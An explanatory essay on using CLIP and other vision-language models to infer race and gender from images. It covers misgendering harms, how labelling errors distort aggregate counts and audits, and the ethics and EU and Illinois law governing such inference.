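Unlike these services, CLIP lets a user add a third label, such as "a photo of a non-binary person." But non-binary people don't share a particular look, so CLIP would match the caption to faces that resemble the training pictures paired with such words, and would probably miss non-binary people who look like conventional men or women. Training on more photographs of trans people might reduce errors for trans men and women, but some people's gender identity still wouldn't be visible in a photograph.

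Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one group are discrimination, even if the group is small and every program makes some errors, and that trans people are already misgendered in many other places. Keyes cites research linking misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. Some proposed uses also carry physical risks. For example, several papers suggest alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet, which could expose trans people to questioning or violence.

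Despite these criticisms, appearance often predicts identity well, as the services' 98% accuracy for people who used #woman shows. But a prediction that is right for most people is still wrong for some, and the photograph may not show that a particular person is one of them.

### When is perception the right thing to measure?

The best defence of perceived labels is that discrimination often depends on perception. A landlord who turns someone away at the door, or a police officer who decides whether to search a car, acts on the race he perceives. Researchers who used only self-identification might miss the cause of the treatment. Hanna and colleagues, who criticise careless racial categories, accept this and list observed race as a suitable measure for studying discrimination.

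Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, show how much perceived race can reveal. They used records from the state patrols of Arizona, Colorado and Texas, where officers write down the race they perceive. Among drivers stopped more than once, 9% had different races on record at different stops. The researchers studied the 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as White at one stop and Hispanic at another, and estimated

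$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta X_{it} + \delta r_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is 1 if police searched driver $i$ at stop $t$, and $r_{it}$ is 1 if the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for everything about the driver that stays the same across stops, $X_{it}$ covers circumstances of the stop, such as time and place, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\delta$ is the effect of perceived race.

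Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver's race as "Hispanic" (95% interval: 0.3 to 0.5). That is about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7%. The estimate stayed similar when Gera and Pierson accounted for location, time and the individual officer. They acknowledge that the search might instead influence the race an officer records, which would also suggest bias, but they think this is less likely because people judge race very quickly.

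Self-reported race could not replace the officers' records in this study. If each driver always gave the same answer, $r_{it}$ would never vary for that driver, and the model could not separate $\delta$ from $\alpha_i$. Running CLIP on each driver's licence photograph would fail for the same reason. The study works because it uses records of the race the officer perceived at the time.

FairFace labels come from people who saw only a cropped face on a screen. An officer who stops a driver also sees the car, hears the driver speak and may read a surname. CLIP estimates what people like the FairFace labelers would say, so its answer is even less direct evidence of what the officer perceived. It can substitute for the officer's perception only if someone has checked that the two agree for similar people in similar circumstances.

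Perceived labels are better suited to testing image models. Appearance is the relevant trait when testing whether CLIP gives crime-related labels more often to people who look Black, because the model receives only the picture. Kärkkäinen and Joo argue that leaving major groups out of a dataset is itself a strong form of discrimination. Without race labels, researchers could not have measured the differences between groups in the tests of CLIP. The results still apply only to the people whom observers placed in each group, and Khan and Fu's experiment suggests that those people may be the more stereotypical members.

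The defence fails when the question concerns identity or experiences that appearance doesn't determine. Under the scheme in Hanna and colleagues' paper, researchers studying voting or rates of illness should ask people directly. Even in studies of discrimination, a photograph can fail to show what the person discriminating perceived. An employer may reject an applicant because of a name before seeing a face, and someone may mistreat a trans woman because he perceives her as trans, which a label of "male" or "female" doesn't record.

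Calling a label "perceived" also does not help the person being labeled. Keyes describes a proposal for billboards that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women. A trans man who sees the billboard switch to dresses as he approaches has been misgendered, even if the software is documented as estimating only perceived gender.

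## What goes wrong when such models are used to count or sort people?

Researchers use CLIP and newer image models to label individuals and to estimate figures for whole groups, such as the share of women in a collection of pictures. A model that mislabels many people can still estimate that share almost correctly if its mistakes cancel out, and a fairly accurate model can give a misleading estimate if its mistakes don't.

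### Filling in missing group labels

A developer who wants a classifier to work equally well for men and women needs to know which training photographs show men and which show women. Many datasets lack this information. Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification*, had CLIP and two models that answer in text, GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT, supply the missing labels. They then trained a new classifier, drawing more pictures from the groups on which it was doing worst. If $L_k$ is the classifier's average penalty on group $k$, that group's share of the next round of training is roughly

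$$w_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}$$

In a test of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, few of which show blond men, ordinary training gave 55.2% accuracy on the worst group. Using CLIP's gender labels raised this to 86.7%, compared with 82.3% for the best method that used no group labels. CLIP's race labels helped less. In a test of judging whether people were under 35, they raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.9% to 80.0%, half a point above the best alternative method.

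These gains came despite many wrong labels. The researchers compared CLIP's grouping with the true one on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. CLIP scored 0.947 for gender on the celebrity photographs but only 0.553 for race on UTKFace. (With two equal groups and equal error rates, 0.553 would mean that about 87% of the labels were right.) Gradually correcting the labels made little difference to the result. Zhang and Chunara argue that faces whose gender the models misjudge show few signs of gender that could mislead the hair classifier. Among blond men, the classifier's average penalty was 1.23 for those whose gender the models got right and 0.0003 for the others.

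Wrong labels did little harm here because they only guided training. But the researchers could confirm the improvement only because people had already labeled their test photographs, and a developer with missing labels would not have such a test set. They also did not test the method on groups that combine several attributes, such as Black women.

### Counting the faces that image generators produce

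Auditors of image generators need to label thousands of synthetic faces. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight image generators and labelled them with FairFace's own model. When the prompt mentioned no emotion, young Black women (under 40) averaged 1.3% of the faces. The benchmark was 5.27%, which they calculated by multiplying the world shares of young, female and Black people. Four generators produced no young Black women, while one exceeded the benchmark, at 6.4%. FLUX made 36% of its faces female and 8.8% Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women. Separate counts of race and gender would not show this shortage.

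To check the labels, Wei and colleagues generated another 40,000 faces from prompts that named a race, gender and age. The FairFace model's labels matched the prompt on gender for 99.2% of the faces and on race for 87.9%, after the researchers merged its least reliable categories. The main audit grouped Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces as "Others" because neither the model nor 19 human raters could tell them apart reliably. The audit therefore can't show whether a generator almost never depicts Indian people but often depicts Latinos.

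Other teams have disagreed about whether CLIP is good enough for this work. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) compared three classifiers and chose FairFace's model because CLIP labelled race poorly, though it labelled gender perfectly. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found the two models almost equally accurate on race in their generated faces, at 95.3% for CLIP and 95.7% for FairFace's model. They tested only four races, leaving out Latino and Middle Eastern because other studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups.

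### Estimating who posts on social media

People who post about an election or an epidemic are not a random sample of the population, so researchers try to work out who they are. In December 2025, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 263 American users of X. They gave it each user's names first, then added more of the profile step by step:

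| Information supplied | Race | Gender | Age (six ranges) | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 69% | 94% | 35% | 23% |
| + short description | 72% | 94% | 44% | 30% |
| + one post | 77% | 95% | 51% | 40% |
| + two more posts | 80% | 97% | 52% | 41% |
| + profile photograph | 85% | 98% | 58% | 49% |

The researchers used the older GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 for the last row because, they report, GPT-5's programming interface did not accept images at the time. The five-point gain in race accuracy, about 13 users, therefore combines the effects of the photograph and the change of model.

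The 85% figure is also probably too high for ordinary users, because Yang and colleagues left out anyone whose race, gender or age seemed ambiguous. Annotators had also determined race mainly by looking at selfies, so a model that sees the photograph has the same evidence they did. Even among these clearer cases, the model correctly identified all three traits for only about half the users, which matters to anyone studying a group defined by all three, such as young Black women.

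### How individual errors distort a total

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how far off a total will be. Suppose a model sorts photographs into White and non-White. Let $p$ be the true White share, $h$ the hit rate (the share of White people it labels White) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of other people it labels White). The measured White share is then

$$m = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

OpenAI's 2021 figures supply both rates, if the race test was indeed a choice between White and non-White. Zero-shot CLIP had a hit rate of 58.3%, and its 91.3% accuracy on non-White faces implies a false-positive rate of 8.7%. For a collection that is 60% White,

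$$m = 0.6 \times 0.583 + 0.4 \times 0.087 \approx 0.385$$

so a clear White majority appears as a minority of about 38%. The linear probe, with rates of 93.4% and 7.2%, would measure 59%. The size of the distortion depends on the collection:

| True White share | Zero-shot CLIP measures | Linear probe measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 16% |
| 19% | 18% | 24% |
| 60% | 38% | 59% |
| 90% | 53% | 85% |

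In the second row, the less accurate classifier gives the more accurate total because its mistakes nearly cancel. FairFace's validation set is 19% White, and zero-shot CLIP would miss about 870 of the White faces but label about 770 other faces White. A researcher who checked only the total on FairFace would conclude that the method works, then get a badly wrong total on a mostly White collection.

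The same thing happens on a smaller scale with gender, where CLIP is much more accurate. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had crowd workers label about 2,000 faces made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. For one prompt, 18.6% of the faces were female, but CLIP counted 20.3%. It mislabelled only about 2.5% of the men, but because men made up four-fifths of the pictures, those errors noticeably raised the count of women. Another classifier was about 97% accurate, but its count for a different generator was off by 5% of the true share. That error is larger than the 2.35% improvement that one earlier method for making generators fairer had reported using the same kind of classifier.

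### Correcting the total

A researcher who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

In the first example, $(0.385-0.087)/(0.583-0.087)$ gives 60%, as it should. Teo and colleagues used the same correction for Stable Diffusion, taking CLIP's error rates from a set of real celebrity portraits, and report a corrected share of 18.7%. (The rates they print give 18.3%, which is still much closer to the truth than 20.3%.)

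The correction makes the result less precise. With 1,000 photographs, a measured share of 38.5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Dividing by $h-f$, which is 0.496 for zero-shot CLIP, doubles that to about 6 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. If $h$ and $f$ were equal, the model would label White and non-White people at the same rates, and the formula would divide by zero.

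With more categories, the single equation becomes a set of equations,

$$\mathbf{m} = M\mathbf{p}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the true shares, $\mathbf{m}$ the measured ones, and each entry of the table $M$ gives the share of one group that receives a particular label. For the fourteen combinations of race and gender in FairFace, $M$ has 196 entries. The equations are hardest to solve for groups that receive similar labels. A model that calls most Southeast Asian people East Asian, as LaViDa-Dream did, provides little information for separating the two totals.

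### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction also assumes that the model's error rates for each group, such as how often it mislabels White faces, are the same on the new photographs as on the test photographs, even if the mix of groups differs.

Suppose the new photographs are clearer and CLIP recognises 80% of the White people in them instead of 58.3%, with the same false-positive rate. In a collection that is 60% White, it measures 51%. A researcher who corrects this with the old rates gets

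$$p = \frac{0.515-0.087}{0.583-0.087} \approx 0.86$$

The corrected figure is 26 points too high, whereas the uncorrected one was only 9 points too low.

Wei and colleagues' results contain a warning sign of this kind. When their prompt asked for a disgusted person, the FairFace model labelled 81.4% of the faces White. But in the check on disgusted faces whose race the prompt had named, it recognised only 80% of the White ones. Applying the formula to these figures gives a White share above 100%, which is impossible. Sampling error could explain this, since the 80% comes from only 800 faces, but even the top of its margin of error gives a White share of 98%. More likely, faces made from prompts that name a race are harder to label than faces made from prompts that don't.

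Wei and colleagues did not use this correction. They argue that errors of ordinary size cannot explain the largest gaps they found, and this is convincing for race. If the model misses some White faces and rarely labels other faces White, the generators produce an even larger share of White faces than the audit reports.

A safer way to correct a total is to have people label a random sample of the new photographs and calculate the model's error rates from their labels. This avoids using error rates from other pictures, though the corrected total still depends on how those people perceive race or gender.

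### How an audit can invent or hide a disparity

Errors that differ between groups can make a balanced collection look unbalanced. *DataComp*'s blurred model recognised the gender of 95.4% of Black women in FairFace but only 79.3% of Black men. The table applies those rates to two collections of 1,000 Black people, assuming that the model gets everyone's race right:

| True number of men and women | Model counts |
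|---|---|
| 500 men, 500 women | 420 men, 580 women |
| 600 men, 400 women | 494 men, 506 women |

The model's labels show a shortage of Black men in the first collection where none exists, and they don't show a real shortage of Black women in the second. An auditor who checked only the model's gender accuracy across all races, which was 91.7%, would have no reason to expect either error.

Labelling errors can also distort audits of decisions, such as who gets a loan. Errors unrelated to the outcome mix the groups together and usually make the gap between them look smaller, while errors related to the outcome can make it look larger. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, using the case of American lending, where companies are often not allowed to ask applicants their race and regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses.

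In one invented example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, while a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. But an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points. In a second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and the auditor finds a gap of 46 points when the true gap is 10.

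Photographs can produce the same effect. Suppose 100 Black women and 100 Black men apply for a job, and 50 of each get an interview. The employer dislikes short hair on women and interviews only 4 of the 20 women who have it. A model that relies on hair, as CLIP partly does, labels those 20 women as men. An audit using these labels would show interviews for 46 of the 80 people labeled as women (57.5%), but only 54 of the 120 labeled as men (45%). It would show a disadvantage for Black men that doesn't exist and miss the discrimination against Black women with short hair.

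Chen and colleagues propose using probabilities instead of firm labels, so that someone with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. In their first example, this gives the correct gap of 40 points. In the second it gives about 18, which is still too high but much better than 46. CLIP's percentages depend on which labels the user supplies, so they can't simply replace these probabilities.

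### Judging one model with another

Auditors who lack human labels may check a model against a second model's labels instead. The measured accuracy then depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels and each model labels 85% of faces correctly. If they err on exactly the same faces, the first model appears to be 100% accurate. If their errors are independent, they agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 74.5%, of the faces, so the first model appears less accurate than it is.

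The problem is worse when the second model also decides who belongs to each group. Suppose a team uses the original zero-shot CLIP to select White faces for testing a new CLIP-type model. The roughly 42% of White faces that CLIP fails to label as White would be left out. The new model would then be tested mainly on faces that a similar model classified correctly, so the results would not show any weakness the two models share.

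Research suggests that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. This happened because the grader marked answers as correct when it shared the mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither paper tested race or gender labels, but many image models learned from similar web captions, so they could easily share errors too.

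Adding more models doesn't necessarily make the results more reliable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors make a consensus of language models look more reliable than it is. *VISTA* (2026) audits image-and-text models by looking for ones that differ from the rest, so it may miss a skew that most of the models share.

In their test on generated faces, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found very strong agreement among CLIP, FairFace's model and a third classifier, DeepFace (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They also compared the labels with the prompts that produced the faces, which is a better test than agreement alone. But the prompts aren't an independent standard if the generator uses a CLIP text encoder, as FLUX does, because CLIP then helps shape how a "Black woman" looks in the pictures it labels. High accuracy on such faces may not carry over to photographs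 of real people.

### A correct total can still leave people mislabelled

Estimating a total doesn't require a correct label for each person. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) recommends *quantification*, a family of methods for estimating each group's share of a sample without trying to determine which group each person belongs to. These methods can account for some changes in the groups' proportions. They also protect people better, because someone could later use a list of guessed races or genders in ways that the people on it never agreed to.

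No similar correction works for a system that sorts individuals. If zero-shot CLIP sorts 1,000 people, 600 of whom are White, it labels about 250 of the White people non-White and about 35 of the other 400 White. The formula can correct the number labeled White from 385 to 600, but it can't identify the 285 mislabeled people.

The chance that a particular label is wrong also depends on who else is in the collection. The share of people labelled White who really are White is

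$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

The share of people labeled White who are White depends on the makeup of the collection, even if the model's error rates stay the same. With zero-shot CLIP's error rates, that share is 91% when 60% of the people in the collection are White, but only 43% when 10% are.

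## When, if ever, is it acceptable to infer race or gender from images?

In 2021 OpenAI measured how well CLIP labels race and gender and published the results. In CLIP's model card, OpenAI says it ran the tests to compare performance across groups and find risks, not to endorse such classification. OpenAI rules out every deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not. It also advises against undeployed uses, such as image search in a controlled setting, unless someone has thoroughly tested the model with a fixed list of labels. Surveillance and facial recognition are out of scope regardless of how well CLIP performs.

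In CLIP's model card, OpenAI excludes surveillance uses and calls them premature because there are too few testing norms and checks to ensure fair use. That reason supports excluding them only until those norms and checks exist, but the rule has no such limit.

OpenAI also warned, when it published the accuracy tables, that a model can be more accurate for every group, with smaller gaps between groups, and still harm some groups more than others. Better testing would not remove this problem. A company might even cite a facial recognition system's high accuracy on an underrepresented group to justify using it, then use it in ways that harm that group most.

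A simple case shows how. Suppose security guards want to question Black visitors, and a camera system labels both Black and other visitors correctly with probability $a$. The guards then question a share $a$ of the Black visitors and $1-a$ of the others, so the gap is

$$a-(1-a)=2a-1$$

The gap is 40 percentage points at 70% accuracy and 94 points at 97%. Each version of the system is equally accurate for both groups, but the more accurate one lets the guards discriminate more thoroughly.

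### What typed labels change

Before models like CLIP, someone who wanted to sort photographs by race needed either a company's service or the time, money and skill to build a classifier from labelled faces. Agarwal and colleagues warn that CLIP-type models may make questionable uses easier because these models work without training data for the task.

OpenAI did not expect CLIP to transform large-scale surveillance, because specialised programs already did common jobs such as facial recognition better. It was more concerned about niche uses for which nobody had built a dataset or model. For instance, a landlord with a doorbell camera would once have struggled to get software that sorts visitors by race, but can now sort them with a short script and a free model.

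Users can also type labels that nobody has tested. Researchers have measured CLIP's accuracy on FairFace's seven race categories, but a user can type "a photo of a Muslim person" or "a photo of an illegal immigrant". CLIP will rank these captions like any others, although a face does not show a person's religion or immigration status. A developer who tests the model on one list of labels therefore can't vouch for its use with others.

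### Never, only for audits, or whenever it works?

The strictest view is that nobody should infer race or gender from images, because sorting people by appearance is itself the harm. Keyes's criticism of gender recognition tends toward this view. On this view, even if a shop's camera correctly labels a customer as a Black woman, she can object that the shop assigned her a race and gender without asking, for a purpose she doesn't know.

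The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take a similar view of race. They hold that systems for assigning people to racial groups from biometric data violate human dignity and also risk discrimination. But the guidelines accept some labelling of datasets, so they don't support a total ban.

On a second view, inference is acceptable only to detect discrimination. The best argument for this view is that a model can treat groups differently whether or not anyone records who belongs to them. Buolamwini and Gebru had to label people's skin type and gender to show how often commercial programs misclassified darker-skinned women. Without those labels, the companies could have gone on citing their overall accuracy. A ban on all labelling would therefore protect people from being sorted by auditors but leave them exposed to systems that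 already treat them differently.

The most permissive view is that inferring race or gender from images is acceptable whenever it is highly and equally accurate for all groups. People judge each other's race and gender by sight all the time, and a blind person may want software to describe the people in a photograph as a sighted friend would. If the software makes the same judgements as the friend, and errs equally rarely for everyone, it isn't obvious why it should be forbidden.

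Unlike a friend guessing someone's race or gender, software can label everyone who passes a camera, store the results and share them. Equal accuracy across groups is also shown only for the groups in the test. FairFace, for example, does not record who is trans, so equal scores on it can hide errors on trans people.

### Surveillance

Cameras that track people by race are the clearest case against the permissive view, because better accuracy makes it easier to single out a group. The other two views rule out such tracking.

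Some police work is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of police using software to search footage for people who match a witness's description of a suspect as a thin woman in her mid-thirties with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes. The 2025 guidelines mention filtering child abuse images by gender, age and other features to help identify victims. A rule against ever inferring gender from images would forbid both searches, as would a rule that allowed it only for audits.

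These searches are limited to finding one person connected with a particular crime, and police can check the software's matches by eye. A camera that labels everyone in a square by race has no such limit. But a vague description could still lead police to stop many people who resemble the suspect only in skin colour, so the witness example is a better argument for searching the footage than for stopping everyone the software finds.

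The second view also has an awkward consequence. An auditor who finds that a facial recognition system makes more errors on Black women may help the manufacturer fix those errors, which may also make the system more effective for surveillance of Black neighbourhoods. OpenAI's warning applies to this case. Before measuring whether a system is equally accurate for everyone, an auditor should ask whether an equally accurate system would be acceptable.

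### Advertising

Keyes gives the example of a billboard that shows cars to men and dresses to women. If its software were right 97% of the time, it would mislabel about 300 of 10,000 passers-by each day. Most of them would see a slightly less relevant advertisement and never notice the error. On the permissive view, this is a small drawback of a useful service.

But the errors would tend to fall on the same people repeatedly. A trans man the software mistakes for a woman will probably get the same result every morning on his way to work. The benefit is also small, because advertisers can show everyone the same ad or choose one to suit the location. Online, a shop can ask customers which products they want to see. Neither of the stricter views would allow the billboard, and it is hard to argue that advertisers need it enough to justify an exception.

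The problem is worse when software infers race, even if it labels people correctly. A landlord could advertise flats only to people whom the software labels White, and the people left out would never learn that the flats existed.

A virtual mirror that shows a customer how make-up would look is different, because the customer chooses to use it and sees what it does. It also doesn't need a race or gender label, because it can work from the colour and shape of the customer's face and let the customer pick the product.

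### A fairness audit

A company that uses software to screen video applications may want to know whether the software rejects Black women more often than others. Where the company can ask applicants their race and gender, that is clearly better than inferring them from the videos. But it may hold thousands of old applications without that information, from people it can no longer reach. If inferring race and gender is never acceptable, the company can't measure any past discrimination against those applicants.

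The permissive view is too lenient about audits. Even if a model's accuracy is high and similar across groups in a published test, it may mislabel people in the company's own videos, and those errors can create or conceal a disparity. Accuracy also doesn't limit how the labels are used afterwards. A manager could use a file of guessed races made for an audit to avoid hiring Black applicants.

Of the three views, the one that allows inference only to detect discrimination fits this case best, but with conditions. The company should need the labels to answer a specific question, check a sample of them against what people report about themselves, and be ready to change or abandon the software if the audit finds discrimination. Otherwise it would be sorting people by race without benefiting them.

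Audits of image generators raise fewer objections. The faces that Wei and colleagues counted were generated, so the labels could not misgender a real person or end up in someone's file, and consent is hardly an issue. The classifier's categories can still distort the results.

### Consent, self-reports and limits on access

Agreeing to be photographed doesn't mean agreeing to be labeled by race. Someone who posted a holiday picture on Flickr in 2010 could not have expected researchers to use it to test race classifiers. The participants in Sony AI's FHIBE dataset, by contrast, agreed to take part for pay and described themselves. This approach works for building a test set, but it can't work for a street camera, because passers-by have no practical way to refuse. Consent is also doubtful in hiring, since an applicant may agree only because refusing seems risky.

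Asking people about themselves avoids most of the problems with guessing from appearance, but the timing matters. Suppose 60 of 200 Black job applicants get an interview (30%), compared with 320 of 800 other applicants (40%). If the company sends its survey after the decisions, rejected applicants may ignore it. If only half of the 140 rejected Black applicants reply, and everyone else does, the interview rate among respondents is $60/130$, or 46%, for Black applicants, which wrongly suggests they did better than the others. Asking everyone when they apply, with an option not to answer, would reduce this risk.

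An auditor can also publish only group statistics and delete the individual labels. The public then learns whether a system treats groups differently without learning how each person was labeled. But statistics for small groups can still expose individuals. If a firm of 70 people reports average pay for fourteen combinations of race and gender, the mean group size is five, and some groups may have only one person, whose salary is then the reported average. Auditors can set a minimum group size, though this hides the smallest groups, where discrimination may already be hardest to detect.

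Until a company deletes the labels, it can limit who has access to them. For example, it can give the labels to a separate audit team and keep them from the managers who hire and promote, store them apart from names, and record who opens the file. These measures restrict misuse by people inside the company, but they depend on the company enforcing its own rules.

### The European ban on inferring race

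The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some uses of race inference since 2 February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(g) covers *biometric categorisation*, which means assigning people to categories on the basis of data about their bodies or behaviour, such as facial images. According to the European Commission, it applies if all five of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
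2. The system is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. The aim is to work out their race or another trait on a short list, which also covers politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, and sexuality.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

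A system that reports only totals may still fall under the ban. The guidelines say the ban doesn't cover a system that categorises a whole group without looking at individuals. But their examples of individual categorisation include software that uses people's bodily features to count them by age, gender and ethnicity. A shop camera that labels each customer's race, adds up the results and deletes the labels would therefore seem to meet the third condition.

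CLIP also makes two of the guidelines' distinctions hard to apply. Under the guidelines, categorising people by clothes or accessories doesn't count as biometric, but CLIP compares the whole picture with a caption, so a user can't easily tell whether a label came from a face or a headscarf. The guidelines also distinguish sorting people by skin colour, which isn't prohibited, from inferring their race. With CLIP, the difference could be whether the user types "a person with dark skin" or "a Black person". A court might disregard the wording if the user's aim was clearly to sort by race, but the guidelines don't discuss this case.

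### The exception for labelling datasets

The ban does not cover labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". The European Commission says that developers may need such labels to check that their data represents all groups equally, and that the AI Act may require this labelling for some systems. One of its examples is labelling data so that a hiring program doesn't learn to invite fewer people from a particular ethnic group to interviews.

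The text of the exception doesn't require a fairness purpose, however. A retailer might argue that it is only labelling a lawfully acquired dataset of customer photographs. If it then used the labels to decide which customers received an offer, it would be categorising people individually, and the exception would be a poor defence. But the guidelines don't precisely distinguish labelling a picture from categorising the person in it.

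The wording on police work is also ambiguous. After mentioning datasets, the exception adds "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which could cover nearly any police use. The Commission reads this more narrowly, as labelling or filtering datasets that police have lawfully acquired. It also notes that a separate EU law already forbids police profiling that leads to racial discrimination.

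Systems that the ban does not cover may still count as *high-risk*, a class with duties such as documentation and human oversight. In its May 2026 draft, the European Commission expects most systems that fall under an exception to be high-risk. A tool that labels race to balance a dataset could therefore be legal and still be subject to these duties.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric categorisation and the other uses on the same list, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to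 comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Why the rules treat gender differently

Gender is not on the list in Article 5(1)(g), so the ban doesn't cover a system that infers only gender. Such a system usually falls outside the high-risk class too, because that class covers sensitive traits protected by Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and Article 9(1) doesn't list gender either.

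The European Commission's published examples include a system that personalises advertising by guessing customers' gender from how they type. Although the system categorises people biometrically, the Commission does not class it as high-risk. Nor does it class border cameras that infer age and gender as high-risk, unless the authorities use the results to assess the risk that a traveller poses.

The billboard that shows men cars and women dresses could therefore be legal in the EU. Its operator would need a lawful basis under the GDPR and would have to notify passers-by, because Article 50 of the AI Act has required notice of biometric categorisation since August 2026. But that notice wouldn't help a trans man whom the billboard misgenders. The distinction follows from which traits the GDPR lists, and the Commission does not argue that mislabelling someone's gender is harmless.

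The examples also leave the treatment of ethnicity unclear. One describes airport cameras that sort travellers partly by ethnic origin, and this system appears to be classed as high-risk rather than banned. The GDPR lists "racial or ethnic origin", while the AI Act's ban mentions only race. It is hard to say whether FairFace labels such as "Latino" or "Southeast Asian" would count as race or ethnicity.

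### Privacy law and the new rule for audits

The GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions that include explicit consent, research with safeguards, and a substantial public interest set out in law. This rule covers a racial label attached to an identifiable person, though it does not automatically cover an ordinary photograph. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the rule applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that zero-shot CLIP mislabels many White faces.

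The AI Act also defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. As the European Commission notes, the GDPR's definition covers only data that can identify a particular person, while the AI Act's definition does not require this. Software can therefore fall under the AI Act's rules on biometric categorisation even if nobody could use its output to identify a person.

For auditors, the most important change came in July 2026. The AI Act had already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a, added by the European Union in the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to those that develop or use other AI systems. Such processing must be strictly necessary, and several further conditions apply:

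- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
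- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

These conditions make many of the safeguards discussed above legal requirements, and they come close to the view that inference is acceptable only to detect discrimination. An auditor who sends applicants' photographs to another company's online model for race labels could break the rule about other parties. Running CLIP on the auditor's own computer would avoid that problem, though CLIP's race labels are less reliable.

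Article 4a permits but doesn't require audits of the systems to which it was extended. A company can therefore avoid finding out whether its software discriminates, unless another law requires it to check.

### Illinois and consent to face scans

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the best-known American biometric law, regulates the collection of face scans regardless of what a company infers from them. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's "face geometry", it must explain in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment lets each person recover damages only once for repeated scans by the same company.

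An Illinois shop with a customer's valid release could scan her face and infer her race without breaking this law, though civil rights laws would still limit how it used the result. In the EU, the AI Act's ban applies even if the customer consents.

It's uncertain whether the Illinois law covers CLIP. The law excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier, and an embedding isn't obviously a record of face geometry. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't cover numerical "face signatures" that Facebook created from photographs, because they could not identify anyone. A company using CLIP could make the same argument. But in OpenAI's test, CLIP could often pick a celebrity's name from a list, so its embeddings contain some information about who a person is.

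### What companies have withdrawn or forbidden

Some companies restricted gender inference before any law required it. In February 2020, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". It said that appearance does not show a person's gender, and cited its own principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. This policy is close to the strict view, but it applied only to one product's labels.

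Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its Face service would stop inferring gender and age, along with emotion and features such as hair and make-up. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until June 2023. Microsoft kept the functions for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. It evidently thought that whether the inference was acceptable depended on the setting.

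Amazon kept the labels "male" and "female" in Rekognition, its image analysis service, but warned customers in the documentation that these describe appearance, not identity. It recommended using the labels for statistics about groups and advised against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services.

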